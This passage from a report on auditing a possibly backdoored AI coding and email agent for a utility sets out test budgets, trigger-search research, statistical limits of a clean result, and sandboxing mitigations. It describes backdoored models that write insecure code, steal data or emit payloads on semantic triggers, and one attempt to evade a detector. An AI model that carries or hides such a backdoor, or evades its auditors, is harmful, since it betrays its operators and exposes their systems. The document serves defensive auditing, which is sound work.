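
Testing in two stages takes far fewer runs. If the twenty scenarios for flawed code all use the same programming tasks, the auditor can first rank them by how often the code has a flaw, without running any controls. The auditor then does new runs of the three worst scenarios and their controls. With a correction for three comparisons, this second stage takes about 550 runs per arm, or 3,300 in total. The auditor can't reuse the ranking runs as confirmation, because the worst of twenty results will usually look bad by chance.

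### Runs for scenarios nobody listed

The auditor should hold back some of the budget, since the list may omit the scenario that triggers the payload. Cutting each listed scenario from 500 runs to 350 lowers the chance of seeing a payload that fires in 1% of runs only from 99.3% to 97%. This frees 9,000 runs, which the auditor could use as follows.

| Use | Runs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
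| 60 listed scenarios, 350 runs each | 21,000 | 97% for a payload that fires on 1% of runs in one scenario |
| The three worst code results, with controls | 3,300 | 80% for each rise in flaws from 19% to 27.2% |
| Retest after fine-tuning, 50 runs per scenario | 3,000 | 95% for a payload that fires on 6% of runs in one scenario |
| 540 unlisted situations, 5 runs each | 2,700 | 97% for a payload that fires on half the runs in one situation |

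The auditor should get the unlisted situations from outside sources rather than invent them, for example by drawing some at random from the utility's logs and asking someone who hasn't seen the list to write others. The retest would have caught the McDonald's payload, whose lowest successful rate was 11.3%, as long as the auditor recognised it as strange.

Holding back a tenth of the budget is a judgement, not a calculated optimum. An auditor who knows little about the victim's business should hold back more.

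### Searching with the weights open

An auditor who has the weights can also search inside the model, and knowing the payload helps with this search. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning in 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. One backdoored model refused to answer anything about fruit. Another gave a fixed reply only to prompts involving both fruit and snow sports, and a third responded to prompts combining astrology with prophetic language.

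The researchers calculated what change in the model's internal activity would make it give the known reply to harmless prompts. They then broke that change into features with labels such as "fruit", using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This recovered all three triggers, and in the astrology case the person searching knew only the reply.

The same methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers searched for changes that would produce its banana warning and found some, but none pointed to peanuts. Qin and colleagues also caution that their backdoors gave fixed replies related to the triggers. A flawed login page has no fixed wording for such a search to target, and its flaw is unrelated to a trigger about electricity.

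*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested searches on a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models. The simplest search added each candidate trigger to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list of about 24,000 random tokens, so the test shows only that the trigger stands out if someone tries it. Each full search also takes about 3.6 million replies, 120 times the utility's budget, although these replies are much shorter than an agent's tasks.

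Many tokens other than the trigger also worked. In one Llama model, half of the random tokens each made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In one Qwen model that sorted prompts into safe and unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer, so the trigger's first-place rank there is uninformative.

To separate triggers from these accidental hits, the researchers measured how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depended on particular weights, and how a candidate word changed that dependence. They expected a planted trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism, whereas an ordinary jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) only weakens that mechanism's output. Hughes and colleagues report that this curvature method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two searches that used the model's gradients.

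Two other results from these models suggest that guessing likely targets helps an auditor. A backdoor for "Joe Biden" also fired on "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of tests, so guessing the right category was enough. Another backdoor made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The researchers call this their stealthiest attack because no particular word triggers it. Yet the strongest version at each model size was negative in 55% to 100% of answers that discussed him. Four questions about Musk would therefore have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it, but an auditor would first have had to think of asking about him.

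### Searching without knowing the payload

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes an attempt to do without any objective. The researchers trained a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because ordinary prompts hardly ever contain the trigger. They then gave both models 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by how much the models still differed.

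One backdoor made the suspect model quote Voldemort to anyone who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not fire it but still ranked first of the 518 groups. Another backdoor fired only when a user both claimed to have a federal job and asked for a policy position, and groups of prompts related to each half of the condition ranked near the top. For the utility, prompts about substations might therefore stand out even if none satisfied the whole trigger.

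Free sampling found much less. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts without a prompt, the approach Microsoft's scanner relies on, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their own score ranked that text second, between two strings of numbers.

Across eight backdoored models, inputs containing the actual trigger differed from ordinary ones by 7 to 205 standard deviations. The ranking of nearby prompts, which is what an auditor would see, was less consistent, scoring 0.40 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A random order scored 0.16 to 0.31. A language model generated the prompt groups without knowing the triggers, but the researchers specified a few close to the triggers by hand, so the results look better than they would in a blind test. The signal was also weaker for censorship in Chinese models. Politically sensitive topics ranked first for a Qwen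 model but missed the top ten for a DeepSeek model.

The need for a clean model is a serious obstacle in the main case. If the utility distrusts the developer, it may also distrust the developer's earlier models and have to use one from another family. When the researchers tested two backdoored Qwen models with Llama as the clean model, the ranking score for the top ten groups fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less. The method also helps little with triggers that are arbitrary strings, because they have no related topics to probe.

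When the researchers tried to evade their own detector, the backdoor became unreliable. In their most successful attempt, the Harry Potter group dropped to 86th place, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of the intended inputs. The researchers treat this as a failure for the attacker, but a saboteur who needs only three firings in 400 requests could easily accept a 13% rate. However, this version also fired on 2% of inputs that should not have triggered it.

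Even a weak ranking can help the auditor allocate the 2,700 runs set aside for unlisted situations. Scoring 5,180 prompts doesn't require the model to write replies, and the training takes about as much compute as a short round of fine-tuning. The auditor could include groups of prompts on the utility's subjects and give some of the reserved runs to the highest-ranked groups.

### Is defence impossible without an objective?

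Hughes and colleagues think that nobody can stop a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. One reason is that models contain countless harmless conditional behaviours. The second, which they call almost tautological, is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

The second reason holds for outputs but not necessarily for weights. The mechanism that recognises the trigger must be in the model even while it is inactive. Khilar found trigger words by comparing weights without knowing the payload, and Haselhorst and colleagues found topics close to the trigger by comparing internal activity. Both methods need a trusted model for comparison, and cryptographic constructions show that some backdoors could defeat any inspection of this kind. Still, the two findings show that the claim does not always hold.

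The first reason is stronger. A ranking of unusual topics doesn't tell the auditor which ones are dangerous. For the Qwen model, it pointed to Chinese politics, where censorship is enough to explain the unusual behavior. Someone still has to work out what the model does on a flagged topic and whether that would harm the buyer, which requires some idea of what an attacker might want. The auditor can therefore leave the attacker's objective until after the search, but does need to consider it.

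The auditor also doesn't need to know the exact payload. The utility can check for stolen data, damaged files and insecure code in the same run. A search inside the model usually has to target one specific behaviour, and tools built for the wrong kind of trigger can fail completely. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a published trigger-reconstruction method flagged two of four models with an explicit trigger and none of 18 models in which the poisoning affected a whole task instead. The method samples each model under 510 settings, as Microsoft's scanner does.

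### What a clean result permits

Suppose the checks find no payload in any of the 21,000 runs, which include 350 for each of the sixty listed scenarios. By the rule of three, the payload rate in any one scenario is below 3/350, or about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. For the same confidence about all sixty scenarios at once, the auditor has to raise the limit to about 2%. Both limits are higher if the checks would miss some payloads.

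An attack could still succeed within these limits. A rate of 0.9% across the utility's 400 relevant requests would mean between three and four firings on average. Lowering the upper limit to an average of 0.1 firings would take 12,000 clean runs in that scenario alone. The audit can rule out a backdoor that fires often in the tested work, but not one that fires once or twice, which may be enough to steal a password.

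A code-quality test gives a range for the difference between the two arms' flaw rates. If each arm has 410 outputs and a flaw rate of 19%, the true difference could still be about five percentage points in either direction.

The auditor's report should state these limits, along with the model version, the scenarios, dates and tools, and the payloads the checks could recognise. It should not call the model free of backdoors. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

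The limits don't apply to a secret string, so the utility has to control what reaches the model. It can have the coding agent install packages from an internal copy that staff have checked, and prevent any agent that reads incoming email from running commands. If a system takes in no outside text, a clean test result covers more of the remaining risk, because an attacker has to depend on natural triggers.

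Microsoft also recommends limiting what an agent can do if a backdoor fires. According to Help Net Security, this means giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated sandboxes, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. These limits would stop many attempts to steal data or damage a machine, whatever the trigger. They do little against flawed code written by the model, which the utility's programmers may put online months later. The programmers should therefore review the model's security-critical code as carefully as they would an unknown contractor's.
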